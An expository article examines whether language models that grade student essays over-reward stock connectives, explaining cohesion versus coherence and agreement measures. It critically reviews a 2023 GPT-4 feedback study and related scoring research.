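# Connectives and coherence: whether language models that grade essays over-reward words such as "first" and "in conclusion"

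## How language models grade essays, and how cohesion differs from coherence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now grade student essays. One complaint is that they over-reward stock connectives such as "first", "second" and "in conclusion", which can open almost any paragraph. The complaint goes back to Yoon, Miszoglad and Pierce (2023). In *Evaluation of ChatGPT feedback on ELL writers’ coherence and cohesion*, they found that GPT-4's comments tended to praise such words even where there were gaps between the ideas, and to fault essays that connected their ideas smoothly without them.

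A model over-rewards a word when it gives an essay more credit for it than the writing deserves. Judging whether a model does this requires some knowledge of how it arrives at a mark. It also requires distinguishing cohesion, the use of words to tie sentences together, from coherence, the fit of the ideas themselves. Linguists have argued over this distinction since the 1970s.

### From trained scorers to prompted ones

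Computers graded essays long before language models did. Project Essay Grade, which dates from 1966, predicted the mark a human grader would give from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. It used linear regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features. The developer sets the weights so that the sums fit the marks people gave to a set of essays. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, describe the systems that followed, from commercial ones such as e-rater, which had more features and used machine learning, to neural networks such as BERT that researchers trained on graded essays. The feature-based systems agreed well with human graders on essays like those in their training sets, but often did poorly on other topics and genres.

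A prompted language model doesn't need a collection of graded essays. The user sends it a prompt containing a description of the task, a rubric (the written description of what an essay must show to earn each score) and the essay. The model returns a score and, if asked, comments. *Context is Enough* (Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar, 2025) used only two sentences of instruction, which cast the model as a competent annotator, followed by the rubric, the essay topic and the essay. *Automated Evaluation of Written Discourse Coherence Using GPT-4* (Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein, 2023) gave the model six things in a fixed order: the task, the rubric, guidelines on terminology and style, six sample responses that experts had already judged, the question the test taker had answered, and the answer. Researchers call a prompt without samples zero-shot and one with samples few-shot. According to *Using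 Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the samples anchor the model's behaviour to a concrete standard.

Prompting a model is convenient, but it makes scores harder to explain. With a regression, anyone who has the equation can look up how much a connective adds to the mark. A prompted model has billions of parameters, none of them labelled "connectives", so finding out what moved a score takes some other method.

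A model's comments on an essay are weaker evidence of how it chose the score than they seem. Naismith and colleagues tried three arrangements: score then explanation, explanation then score, and score alone. Agreement with human graders did not differ significantly among them. When the score came first, the explanation could not have influenced it. When the explanation came first, the score could still have rested on something else, since a model can write a plausible justification that does not reflect its actual basis for a decision. Naismith and colleagues warn against treating such rationales as insight into how the model arrived at the rating, even when they are true of the essay. A comment therefore cannot establish whether "first" and "second" affected the score, whether it praises those words or doesn't mention them.

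Rephrasing a question or reordering the samples can change a model's output, and Xiong and colleagues point out that this makes the prompt a potential source of measurement error. Strictly, then, a finding about GPT-4 applies only to the prompt used.

### Scores, essay collections and agreement

Essays can be graded with one holistic score for the whole essay or with separate analytic scores for traits such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. Of the 65 studies that Li's group reviewed, 37 used analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic ones. The choice matters here because an unearned bonus for connectives might be hard to detect in a holistic score but should be visible in a separate score for cohesion.

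Experiments on essay scoring lean on a few public collections:

- **ELLIPSE** holds about 6,500 essays by English language learners in grades 8 to 12 of US schools, with an overall score and six analytic scores for each, cohesion among them, on a scale from 1 to 5 in half points.
- **ASAP** supplied the essays for a 2012 competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, and has two later relatives with confusingly similar names: ASAP++, which adds trait scores such as organization to the original essays, and ASAP 2.0, a set of 24,728 persuasive essays by students in grades 6 to 10, each with one holistic score from 1 to 6.
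- **TOEFL11**, a corpus that Educational Testing Service published in 2013, consists of English writing by non-native speakers.

All of these come with human scores, and the usual way to grade the grader is to compare its scores with the human ones. The commonest measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays to which the human gave score $i$ and the model gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were paired at random. It equals the count of $i$'s among the human scores times the count of $j$'s among the model's, divided by the number of essays. The square makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

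Suppose a human gives four essays scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The model is off by one point on the first and last essays, so the squared differences add up to 2. The chance figure comes from pairing every human score with every model score. The squared differences for those sixteen pairs add up to 24, and dividing by the number of essays gives 6. QWK is then 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. On the scale that Li and colleagues adopt, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are good and higher values are very good.

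Correlation, the next most common measure, does not penalize a model for scoring every essay too high by the same amount. If the model had given 2, 3, 4 and 5, each one point too high, the correlation would be a perfect 1, while QWK would be 1 − 4/14, or 0.71.

Reported values range from 0.00 to 0.97. Some of the spread comes from the kind of score and the kind of prompt. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with two prompts, one giving only the names of the traits and the scale, the other giving the full rubric. On the holistic scores of ASAP 2.0, their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.53 with the short prompt and 0.60 with the full rubric. On the six ELLIPSE traits, which include cohesion, the rubric's longer descriptions lowered the model's agreement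 with human graders from 0.32 to 0.24.

Even high agreement with human graders would not show that a model avoids over-rewarding connectives, because QWK measures how often and how closely two graders' scores match, not the reasons for the scores. Sunny and colleagues prompted a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the ELLIPSE rubric and got a QWK of 0.36 for cohesion. They then fitted a regression to ten simple counts, such as the numbers of words, sentences, characters, nouns and long words. The regression agreed with the human cohesion scores better than the prompted model did, although none of the counts measures whether one idea follows from another. Adding a measure of how predictable each sentence is from the sentences before it improved the result again, so the counts had not captured everything. Similarly, a scorer that only counted connectives would agree with human graders in any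 collection where the better-organized essays happened to contain more of them. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning.

### Ties between sentences

The modern study of cohesion starts with *Cohesion in English* (1976), by the linguists M. A. K. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan. They argued that a text differs from a set of unrelated sentences because it has ties. A tie links two items in different sentences, where the reader needs one to interpret the other. Their stock example comes from a cookery book: "Wash and core six cooking apples. Put them into a fireproof dish." The reader needs "six cooking apples" in the first sentence to interpret "them" in the second.

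Mosenthal and Tierney (1983), in *Cohesion*, set out five kinds of tie. Reference is the kind just described. In substitution, a word such as "one" replaces an earlier noun, as in "the larger one" after a mention of two books. Ellipsis leaves out words for the reader to supply ("Have you seen the movie? Yes, I have"). Conjunction is the use of connectives. Lexical ties arise when a writer repeats a word or uses words that often appear together, such as "weather" and "Saturday's rain". An essay without a single "however" or "secondly" may still be highly cohesive through its pronouns and repeated nouns, so a grader who judges cohesion by connectives alone measures only a small part of it.

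Halliday and Hasan wrote that an analysis of cohesion will not show whether a text is good or bad. But they also made cohesion one of two conditions for a text's coherence, the other being its fit with the situation, and critics immediately attacked that claim.

Morgan, in *Toward a Rational Model of Discourse Comprehension*, argues that this explanation of the recipe is circular. The two sentences are supposed to form a connected text because "them" refers to the apples. But a reader knows that it refers to the apples, and not to the writer's bachelor uncles, only by first assuming that the recipe makes sense. The tie between the sentences therefore depends on an assumption of coherence.

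Morgan and Sellner later argued, in a passage that Mosenthal and Tierney quote, that repeated words are a result of coherent content and that it is a mistake to treat them as its source. A coherent biography of Churchill will be full of "Churchill", "he" and "his" because it is about Churchill.

The studies that Mosenthal and Tierney collected mostly support the critics. In one, the weak sections of poor writers' compositions contained more ties than the coherent sections. In another, the number of ties differed between biographical essays and essays on a literary theme, since biographies use "he" and "his" often, but within either set it did not distinguish the essays that readers found coherent from those they did not. One study did find that people read faster and remembered more when a text had more ties, but its low-cohesion texts also treated their topics more briefly, so the ties may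 not have caused the difference.

*Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency* (Crossley and McNamara, 2010) reviews experiments in which added cohesion helped many readers understand a text, especially those who knew little about its subject. For readers who know the subject well, such as a teacher marking her fortieth essay on distance learning, added cohesion can instead hinder understanding, because gaps make them work out the connections themselves.

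Crossley and McNamara define cohesion as the presence of explicit cues in the text and coherence as the understanding that a reader derives from it. Other writers treat coherence as a property of the text itself. Toolan (2011), in *Coherence*, takes a definition from the text linguists de Beaugrande and Dressler, who describe it as the configuration of concepts and relations underlying the surface of the text. For marking essays, these two definitions of coherence are nearly equivalent, provided the reader is competent and reads with goodwill. Here, coherence means that the ideas of a text fit together and advance a point, whether or not any word marks the links, and cohesion means the visible ties.

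By these definitions, cohesion is neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. The standard example showing that it is not necessary is a conversation between a couple at home, which Toolan repeats from the linguists Brown and Yule. One says that the doorbell is ringing, and the other replies, "I'm in the bath." No word in the reply links it to the remark, but the reply is still easy to understand.

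Coherence has a local side, which is whether each sentence follows from the last, and a global side, which is whether the text as a whole has an overall point. Ulbaek (2016) discusses a story by the linguist Teun van Dijk that illustrates the difference. John is ill, so he calls the doctor, but the doctor cannot come because his wife wants to go to the theatre. The play is *Othello*, and she does not want to miss it because of what she thinks of Shakespeare. The connectives "so", "but" and "because" are all correct and each sentence follows from the last, yet the story drifts away from John and never returns to him. Connectives can at best be evidence of local coherence.

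### Relations with and without a word to mark them

Relations such as cause, contrast, support, illustration and sequence hold the ideas of a text together. A relation is explicit when a connective marks it and implicit when the reader has to infer it. The causal relation is explicit in "The road was icy, so the bus was late" and implicit in "The road was icy. The bus was late", which hardly anyone would read as two unconnected reports.

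Morgan gives a neater example: "The world is flat. It says so in the Encyclopedia." The second sentence is evidence for the first, even though no "because" or "for" connects them. He adds that the relation strictly holds between the facts the writer asserts, or between the acts of asserting them, rather than between the sentences, which are only strings of words. Here the writer makes the second assertion to make the first more believable. If he is right, a program that looks for coherence in the wording can find at most traces of it.

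*Cohesion Is Not Coherence* (Carrell, 1982) uses the example "The picnic was ruined. No one remembered to bring a corkscrew." Someone who attributes coherence to cohesive ties might reply that "picnic" and "corkscrew" form a lexical tie because the words often occur together. But readers can see neither the tie nor the sense unless they know that people take wine on picnics and that wine bottles have corks. Readers who know this understand the remark before they need to count any ties.

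Some connectives also make stronger claims than others. "Because" makes a claim that may be false. If a strike made the bus late, "because the road was icy" is an error, and a grader can mark it as one. "First" means only that a list has begun. "Second" means that another item of the same list follows, which is untrue if the paragraph repeats the previous item. "In conclusion" means that what follows draws on what came before. These claims are so weak that the words fit almost anywhere, and a grader can check them only by reading the paragraphs they introduce.

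### One passage in four versions

Cohesion and coherence can vary independently, as the versions below show. Each argues that a library should open on Sundays. The ideas support the claim in the top row but not in the bottom row. The right-hand column adds only "First", "Second" and "In conclusion" to the text on the left.

| | Without stock connectives | With stock connectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideas linked** | The town library should open on Sundays. Many students share a bedroom and have no quiet place to study. On weekdays the library closes at five, an hour after the school bus gets in. A Sunday opening would give them one full day at a desk. | The town library should open on Sundays. First, many students share a bedroom and have no quiet place to study. Second, on weekdays the library closes at five, an hour after the school bus gets in. In conclusion, a Sunday opening would give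 them one full day at a desk. |
| **Ideas unlinked** | The town library should open on Sundays. Many students prefer films to books and watch them on their phones. Last year the library got a new roof, a month after the town fair closed. A Sunday match would give the visitors one more chance to win. | The town library should open on Sundays. First, many students prefer films to books and watch them on their phones. Second, last year the library got a new roof, a month after the town fair closed. In conclusion, a Sunday match would give the visitors one more chance to win. |

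Of the two left-hand passages, only the top one gives reasons to open on Sundays: the crowded bedrooms and the early closing time. The films, the roof and the football in the bottom one are not reasons to do so. Length and grammar don't explain the difference, since both passages have 46 words and much the same sentence patterns. Nor does repetition, since the bottom passage repeats "library", "town" and "Sunday" across its sentences. Readers of the top left passage easily supply the missing "because". The bottom right passage contains "first", "second" and "in conclusion" but still makes no argument.

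A grader who tracks coherence will score both passages in the top row higher than both in the bottom row, and will score the left and right passages in each row about the same. A grader who tracks stock connectives will give higher scores to the right-hand column. Real graders, human or otherwise, may do some of each, which will show in how they score the top-left and bottom-right passages.

Connectives can still justify a small difference in the grade. In the top row, "First" and "Second" show a hurried reader that the writer has two reasons, and a small credit for that would be fair. In the bottom row, "In conclusion" introduces a sentence that is not a conclusion, and a strict grader might take something off. Because the same four words can deserve a small credit in one essay and a small penalty in another, it matters whether a model values them in proportion to what they do, not simply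 whether it values them.

### The ELLIPSE cohesion rubric

A rubric's wording can also lead a grader to over-reward connectives. Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ELLIPSE cohesion scale because, in their view, it covers both cohesion and coherence, although it has no separate criterion for coherence. Each band of the scale is paraphrased below in two parts, first what it requires of the ideas and their arrangement, then what it requires of the cohesive ties.

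| Score | Organization and ideas | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Consistently well controlled; ideas overlap as they should | A variety of effective devices, such as reference and transitional words and phrases, linking ideas across sentences and paragraphs |
| 4 | Generally well controlled; overlap of ideas generally appropriate | A range of devices in appropriate use, with the same two examples |
| 3 | Generally controlled | Devices present but of few types; some repetitive, mechanical or faulty use |
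| 2 | Only partly developed; ideas not in logical order | Some basic devices, with inaccuracy or repetition |
| 1 | No clear control; ideas unclear | Devices absent, or present without success |

The original scale has no columns, and each band is a single run of phrases. In most essays the columns probably agree well enough, since students who organize their ideas tend to manage their sentences too, but they can disagree. The bottom right passage about the library belongs in band 1 or 2 for its ideas, but its "First" and "Second" are at least basic devices. The top left passage argues clearly but contains no transitional words. The scale has no rule for combining the two parts, so it is unclear whether this passage should get a 4 or a 5 for its organization or a lower score because it lacks those words.

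A careful reading favours the first answer. The top two bands mention transitional words only as an example, alongside reference, and the passage does have reference ("them") and repeated nouns. Band 3 lists the opposite fault, mechanical use of connectives, so "first, second, third" does not by itself earn a high mark. However, the phrase "transitional words and phrases" occurs only in bands 4 and 5, and a hasty grader looking for evidence of a high mark will find such words much sooner than an "appropriate overlap of ideas".

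Recent work has added to the ambiguity by using "cohesion" in different senses. Kucia and colleagues group the ELLIPSE cohesion trait with higher-order concerns, meaning global qualities of a text such as development and organization, rather than with grammar and vocabulary. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combines the two notions in one criterion, that the essay shows strong organization *and* uses cohesive devices to connect ideas, and keeps the rubric's levels from 1 to 5, so a single level covers both. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) uses "cohesion" narrowly, to mean only connectives and sentence-joining. The researchers lowered it in exam essays while aiming to leave the other criteria unchanged, and two trained graders who looked at every altered essay could tell in each case which criterion had been lowered. So people can recognize cohesion in the narrow sense by itself,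 but a result about it does not carry over to the ELLIPSE cohesion trait.

The ASAP++ scale for organization does not mention connectives; its top band requires a clear flow of ideas, each complete in itself. The coherence rubric of Naismith and colleagues numbers the clarity of ideas, their sequence and linking, and the overall structure separately. Its second-highest band allows some overuse and some underuse of linking devices, while its top band requires devices so natural that they "do not attract any attention". A student who opens every paragraph with a word such as "first" or "second" would have trouble meeting that standard, however good the argument.

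Under the ELLIPSE scale, by contrast, a comment that an essay lacks transitional words can be accurate and relevant to half of the rubric without identifying what is wrong with the essay's reasoning. The same comment can also apply to an essay whose reasoning is sound.

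## The 2023 study: what GPT-4 praised and what it missed

When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on student essays in 2023, it often pointed out missing transitional words. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and teachers were learning from YouTube videos how to grade with it, but no one had systematically evaluated its comments on organization and coherence. Older writing software had commented poorly on these qualities. MY Access!, a commercial program, filled in generic templates based on the rubric, and students and teachers who tried such programs in English classes complained that the feedback was inaccurate and redundant. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know what a teacher with no computing background would get from GPT-4, so they started with the prompts from the videos and made only light adjustments by hand.

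### Fifty essays, two prompts and two teachers

The essays came from the ELLIPSE collection. English learners in grade 12 had written them about distance learning, three-year high school programs or positive attitudes, and the essays averaged 405 words. Yoon and colleagues selected them by the cohesion scores human raters had given them. They took fifteen essays at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, and all they could find at the ends of the scale, two with a 1 and three with a 5. They left out essays with half-point scores because they thought neighbouring levels were too similar to produce noticeably different feedback.

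GPT-4 received a short instruction, the ELLIPSE cohesion rubric and one essay at a time. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. One version of the instruction asked for a score and up to 100 words of feedback. The other asked for the score first, then for comments on both problems and strengths, with example sentences from the essay.

Two of the study's three authors, who had both long taught English learners, judged GPT-4's comments and wrote their own feedback for comparison. They knew which comments were GPT-4's. They had in mind the five-paragraph essay taught in American schools, in which the introduction takes a position and previews the arguments, three paragraphs develop them, and a conclusion draws them together. Teachers with a looser idea of a good essay might have judged some of GPT-4's comments more kindly.

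### Agreement with the human scores

GPT-4's scores were close to the human ones, with a QWK between 0.78 and 0.82 depending on the prompt and no score more than one point off. Essay length cannot explain this agreement, since word count correlated with the human scores at only 0.34, compared with 0.81 or more for GPT-4. Yoon and colleagues also tried adding sample essays to the prompt. They write that the samples lowered agreement, but the figures in their table are slightly higher with samples than without, so the comparison doesn't support a conclusion either way.

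Sunny and colleagues got a QWK of only 0.36 for cohesion on essays from the same collection. Their model was much smaller, but the choice of essays probably explains part of the difference. Crossley, Tian and colleagues report in *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus* that at least two trained raters scored each essay and that the published score is an average of two ratings. The raters' initial agreement on cohesion was moderate (an unweighted kappa of 0.56), and the compilers removed 2,408 essays whose ratings they considered unreliable. A half-point average generally means that the two raters disagreed. Yoon and colleagues left out the half-point essays, so they mostly kept essays on which the raters had agreed, which are presumably easier for a model too.

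The even spread of scores also raised GPT-4's QWK. With the second prompt and no samples, GPT-4 matched the human score on 59% of the essays and missed by one point on the other 41%, so the average squared difference was 0.41. A QWK of 0.81 means that this was 19% of the difference expected by chance, which must have been about 2.2. In ELLIPSE as a whole, most scores lie near the middle, so scores paired at random differ less. If the difference expected by chance were half as large, the same errors would give a QWK of 0.62.

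Still, on these essays a teacher could have used GPT-4's scores without going far wrong. The comments were much worse.

### Comments built from the rubric

A typical piece of feedback had four sentences and 62 words. On average, a third of the sentences stated a problem, 31% gave an example from the essay, 22% were praise, 14% were general suggestions, and only 1% supplied a correction.

Praise made up only 1% of GPT-4's feedback on essays with a score of 1 or 2, although many of these had a clear main idea and arguments for it. GPT-4 wrote that one of the two lowest-scoring essays, about online classes (e1 in Yoon and colleagues' paper), lacked coherence and clear organization. The teachers thought its main idea was "quite clear" and its arguments were relevant, but they wanted more supporting detail.

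Most of the general statements, favourable or not, copied the rubric or slightly reworded it. The overlap in content words (excluding words such as "the" and "of") was 79%. GPT-4 repeated the same sentences for different essays, and sometimes took them from the wrong score band. It told several students whose essays had a 3 that their essays lacked transitional words and phrases, which is closest to the rubric's description of a 1.

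According to the study's results section, all the feedback mentioned cohesive devices or transitions; according to its conclusion, "the majority" did. Mentioning them is not a fault in itself, because cohesive devices appear in every band of the rubric, and a grader who follows it will have something to write about them. Human graders mention them too. For their prompts in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024) took a sample from the scoring guidelines for the ASAP essays. In that sample, the person who justified the mark noted some organization but few transitions.

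Many of GPT-4's remarks were wrong or irrelevant. Transitions were not the main problem in the two weakest essays that the teachers discuss, and adding more would not have made either clearer.

GPT-4 also treated repetition superficially, flagging it mainly where the exact words recurred. It criticized "many students" in one essay and a repeated phrase about online classes in another. An essay about online classes will use that term many times, and the teachers considered repeating words from the essay's topic harmless, and often a sign that the student was trying to tie each paragraph to the thesis with a limited vocabulary. When a student repeated an idea in different words, GPT-4 usually missed it, even where the repetition ran over several paragraphs.

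GPT-4 did better at finding unclear sentences. The ones it picked out were hard to understand, and every sentence it quoted was in the essay. But it found them mainly by their grammar and vocabulary errors, and it tended to miss grammatical sentences that were unclear in meaning or unconnected to the sentences around them. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this could make scores too low for essays with many language errors and too high for essays with faults of meaning, but they inferred this from comments and did not test it.

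### Essays e5 and e4

In essay e5, the student used "First", "Then", "Finally" and "In conclusion". GPT-4 credited the essay with a clear structure but called its cohesive devices limited and repetitive, giving the repeated phrase "we can sleep more" as its example. It also said the essay lacked transitional words and phrases, which is false. The teachers found a different and more serious fault: two paragraphs made the same point, so the argument did not advance. A student who followed GPT-4's advice would reword "we can sleep more" and add some transitional words, but the two paragraphs would still make the same point.

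Essay e5 does not fit well with the complaint that GPT-4 over-rewards stock connectives. The essay had four of them, and GPT-4's comment mentioned none. They may have contributed to the remark about clear structure, but nothing in the comment shows that they did.

In e4, an essay in favour of distance learning, the student argued both that it is good not to attend school every day and that it is good to be in school. The teachers thought this contradiction made the essay hard to follow, and that the student needed to take a firm position and support it throughout. GPT-4 missed the contradiction. It called the essay generally well organized and praised its transitional phrases, but criticized the repetition of "Many students" and a lack of variety in cohesive devices. The teachers said the essay used only a few such devices and did not repeat them.

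But the human raters of the ELLIPSE collection had given e4 a 4 out of 5 for cohesion, and "generally well organized" is more or less how the rubric describes a 4. If GPT-4 overrated this essay, the human raters did too. Yoon and colleagues are not quite consistent either, since elsewhere they count e4 among four essays that were coherent in that they took a stance. Deciding whether a student essay has a gap in its ideas is a matter of judgement, and here two people made that decision.

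### Praise for "first", complaints about its absence

The study became known for its remark on the examples GPT-4 gave of good and bad transitions. In its feedback on essay e8, GPT-4 wrote that "one", "two" and "three" helped to connect ideas across paragraphs. In e9 it said the same of "secondly", "on the other hand" and "in addition". Yoon and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 tended to "over-reward the use of simplistic cohesive devices", praising words such as "first", "second" and "in conclusion" even where the transitions were not smooth and the ideas had gaps. They also report that essays which connected their ideas smoothly without such words tended to get negative feedback about the "absence of transitional words".

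Together these tendencies would be a serious fault, because they would mean that GPT-4 praised a passage like the one about the library's new roof, which has a "First" and a "Second" but no argument, and criticized the passage that gives two good reasons without numbering them.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its claim. Yoon and colleagues print GPT-4's praise for e8 and e9 but do not describe the gaps in those essays, so readers must trust them or look up the essays in the public collection. They identify no smooth essay that GPT-4 complained about. The essay they discuss in detail that GPT-4 wrongly criticized for missing transitions is e5, which had the transitions but did not advance its argument.

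The study also gives no count of how often this happened. Measuring the tendency would require sorting the essays by whether they had stock connectives and whether their ideas held together, then counting how often GPT-4 praised or criticized the transitions in each group. Suppose it praised the connectives in eight out of ten incoherent essays that contained them. If it also praised them in eight out of ten coherent essays, its praise did not depend on coherence. If it praised them in all ten coherent essays, its praise depended partly on coherence but was sometimes mistaken. The phrase "tended to" is compatible with either result.

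"Over-reward" can also mean either too much praise in a comment or too many points in a score. A teacher can write "nice use of 'firstly'" in the margin and still give the essay a 2, or add half a point for a tidy-looking list without mentioning it. The observation about "first" and "second" comes only from GPT-4's comments. The paper does not give GPT-4's scores or the human ones for e8 and e9, so we can't tell whether the praise went with a higher mark than the essays deserved. Across all 50 essays, GPT-4's scores agreed well with the human ones, so large errors of this kind are unlikely, but there could be many small ones.

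### Connectives added and removed

Yoon and colleagues tested the scores directly in one experiment. They took four essays with human scores from 1 to 4. They added stock connectives to the two weaker essays and removed them from the two better ones, then gave each edited essay to GPT-4 with the same prompt as before. The two teachers confirmed that the edits had not significantly changed the essays' quality, so a good grader would have given them the same scores as the originals.

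| Essay | Human score | Edit | GPT-4's comment after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1 | Added "first", "second" and "finally" at the start of body paragraphs | No change |
| e2 | 2 | Added "first", "second", "finally" and "in conclusion" at the start of paragraphs | Ideas still not in logical order; the step from "Second" to "Finally" is disjointed |
| e3 | 3 | Removed "the first", "the second", "the last" and "conclusion" | Structure still clear; transitions between paragraphs could be smoother |
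| e4 | 4 | Removed "in my conclusion" from the last paragraph | A clear progression of ideas; no more complaint about repetition |

None of the four scores changed.

GPT-4's comments do not fit the idea that it praises stock connectives whenever they appear. Adding three of them to e1 did not change the feedback. In e2, GPT-4 quoted two of the added words but gave the student no credit for them. It called the step between those paragraphs disjointed, which is reasonable when "Second" and "Finally" begin paragraphs that do not follow from each other. Here GPT-4 seems to have distinguished effective from ineffective use of transitional words, although Yoon and colleagues write that it could not.

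The new comment on e3 is closer to what the study describes. GPT-4's feedback already included a suggestion to use more transitional words when the essay still had its "first", "second" and "last". Without those words, the feedback also included a criticism of the transitions between paragraphs and a suggestion to vary them more.

The comment on e4 changed more strangely. After Yoon and colleagues removed "in my conclusion", GPT-4 praised the essay's clear progression of ideas, though the contradiction was still there. It also no longer criticized "Many students", and cited a sentence containing those words as an example of an appropriate cohesive device. Removing a phrase from the last paragraph doesn't explain these changes. Almost any small edit could probably have led GPT-4 to write a somewhat different comment, and Yoon and colleagues did not test this with a neutral edit, such as replacing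 one noun with a synonym. Some of the changes in the comments may therefore have nothing to do with connectives.

The choice of essays is another weakness. The researchers added connectives only to essays with a score of 1 or 2, which GPT-4 hardly ever praised for anything. Undeserved praise would be more likely for a middling essay with competent language but gaps in its ideas.

Yoon and colleagues say they had thought the scores might rise, since GPT-4 kept recommending more transitional words. They call it reassuring that simply inserting such words did not raise the scores. They add that four essays are very few, and that only extensive studies could establish whether GPT-4 would resist students' attempts to game it.

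They also worry that a student who takes GPT-4's advice and adds the connectives will get neither a better essay nor a better score, and may end up frustrated and distrustful of the system. This is almost the reverse of the danger that "over-reward" suggests, which is that students would learn to raise their scores with stock connectives without writing better essays. In these four essays, the connectives did not raise the score, although GPT-4 had recommended something very like them.

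### What four unchanged scores can show

The rubric has only five levels, so a small bonus for connectives could easily leave an essay's score unchanged. In a simplified model, GPT-4 places each essay on a continuous scale and reports the nearest whole number. If stock connectives were worth a quarter of a point, adding or removing them would change the reported score of about one essay in four. The chance of seeing no change in four essays would then be 0.75⁴, or 32%. With a bonus of half a point, it would be 6%. The exercise is therefore fair evidence against a bonus of half a point or more, but almost none against a quarter of a point.

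Some models use only part of the scale, which makes small differences between essays even harder to see. In *MAGIC* (2025), the open model Gemma 3 12B graded practice essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Its trait scores stayed close to the average, while human graders used the full range. Larger editing experiments with finer measures can detect effects that don't show up in four whole-number scores.

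GPT-4's praise for "first" and "second" does not show that these words raised its scores, since a model's comments may not reflect what affected its score. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with open models that rated teachers' feedback to pupils from 1 to 7, using transcripts of mathematics lessons. The researchers asked each model to list the ten sentences that mattered most, deleted these one at a time and had the same model score the transcript again. After all ten deletions, the score had fallen by an average of 0.03 to 0.39 points, depending on the model. The listed sentences had some influence, since deleting random ones made even less difference in the three models checked, but the effects were small and often erratic. A lesson transcript is much longer than an essay, so these figures cannot be applied to GPT-4's marks.

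Scoring and commenting can also be fairly independent tasks for a model. Stahl and colleagues had the small open model Mistral 7B grade the ASAP essays in several ways. Its average QWK was 0.529 when it only gave scores, 0.517 when it gave the score and then feedback, and 0.527 when the feedback came first. Twelve people judged a sample of the feedback and, on average, found it most helpful when the model gave no score. A model that comments poorly may therefore still score tolerably, as GPT-4 seems to have done in 2023.

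Models newer than GPT-4 write less generic comments. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models that commented on graduate students' academic English identified more problems than the human assessors did, and described them specifically. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), 91% of the AI feedback texts were mostly specific to the student's essay and another 8% were highly specific. Newer models' comments still follow the rubric closely. Students in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) counted this among the strengths of AI feedback, though one said the AI gave more comments than fellow students did but that they were "often superficial".

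More specific comments are not necessarily more accurate. GPT-4 correctly quoted a phrase from essay e5 but missed what was wrong with the essay. None of these later figures measures how often a model praises connectives that do not link ideas, so they do not show whether the fault found in 2023 has persisted.

The study found that GPT-4's comments focused heavily on transitional words, were sometimes false, and missed contradictions and repeated ideas. It does not show that stock connectives inflated the scores. Yoon and colleagues tested this on only four essays and found no inflation.

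## Over-rewarded compared with what? Connectives in human and model scores

The meaning of "over-reward" depends on what the model's output is compared with. Yoon and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with the judgement of two teachers. In that comparison, a model over-rewards a connective when its comments praise one that expert readers think does nothing for the essay. If the comparison is with human scores, a model over-rewards connectives when they count for more in its scores than in those of human graders. If the comparison is between two versions of one essay, a model over-rewards connectives when adding them raises its score without improving the essay.

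A model may do one of these without the others. Suppose it gives a 1 to the library passage about the new roof and the football match, and a 2 to the same passage with "First", "Second" and "In conclusion" added. The extra point is unearned, but if human graders also add a point, the model gives connectives no more weight than they do. If the graders add two points, the model gives connectives less weight than they do. The model's comment may not mention the connectives.

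Excess weight is the easiest of these to study on a large scale, because a program can count the connectives in thousands of scored essays in seconds. The results so far do not show that models give connectives more weight than human graders do. The results are also a poor guide to what either kind of grader rewards.

### Transition phrases in 3,352 essays

Kundu and Barbosa (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced. Their essays came from two ASAP sets. In one, 1,783 eighth-graders wrote a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers. In the other, 1,569 seventh-graders wrote about patience, mostly as a story. Two human raters had scored every essay. Kundu and Barbosa gave each model the students' question, the raters' rubric and the essay, and asked for a score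 and an explanation.

They then counted the total number of transition phrases in each essay and the number of different ones, using a list from the website of the writing tool Grammarly. The list includes words such as "however" and "therefore" as well as stock connectives. They calculated how each count correlated with the scores. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

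The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 for the human raters, from 0.24 to 0.36 for Llama 2, and from 0.03 to 0.09 for GPT-3.5. On this measure, human scores were somewhat more strongly related to connectives than Llama 2's scores were, and far more strongly than GPT-3.5's, which is the opposite of what the complaint about over-reward would suggest.

Kundu and Barbosa take the difference to show that human raters are better than language models at judging the logical progression of ideas through the skilful use of connecting words. But a count of connectives cannot support this, because it includes every "therefore", whether or not the sentence after it follows from the one before. A rater who recognized logical progression would reward only the connectives that fit, while a rater who was merely impressed by connectives would reward them all. Either rater could produce a correlation of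 0.34.

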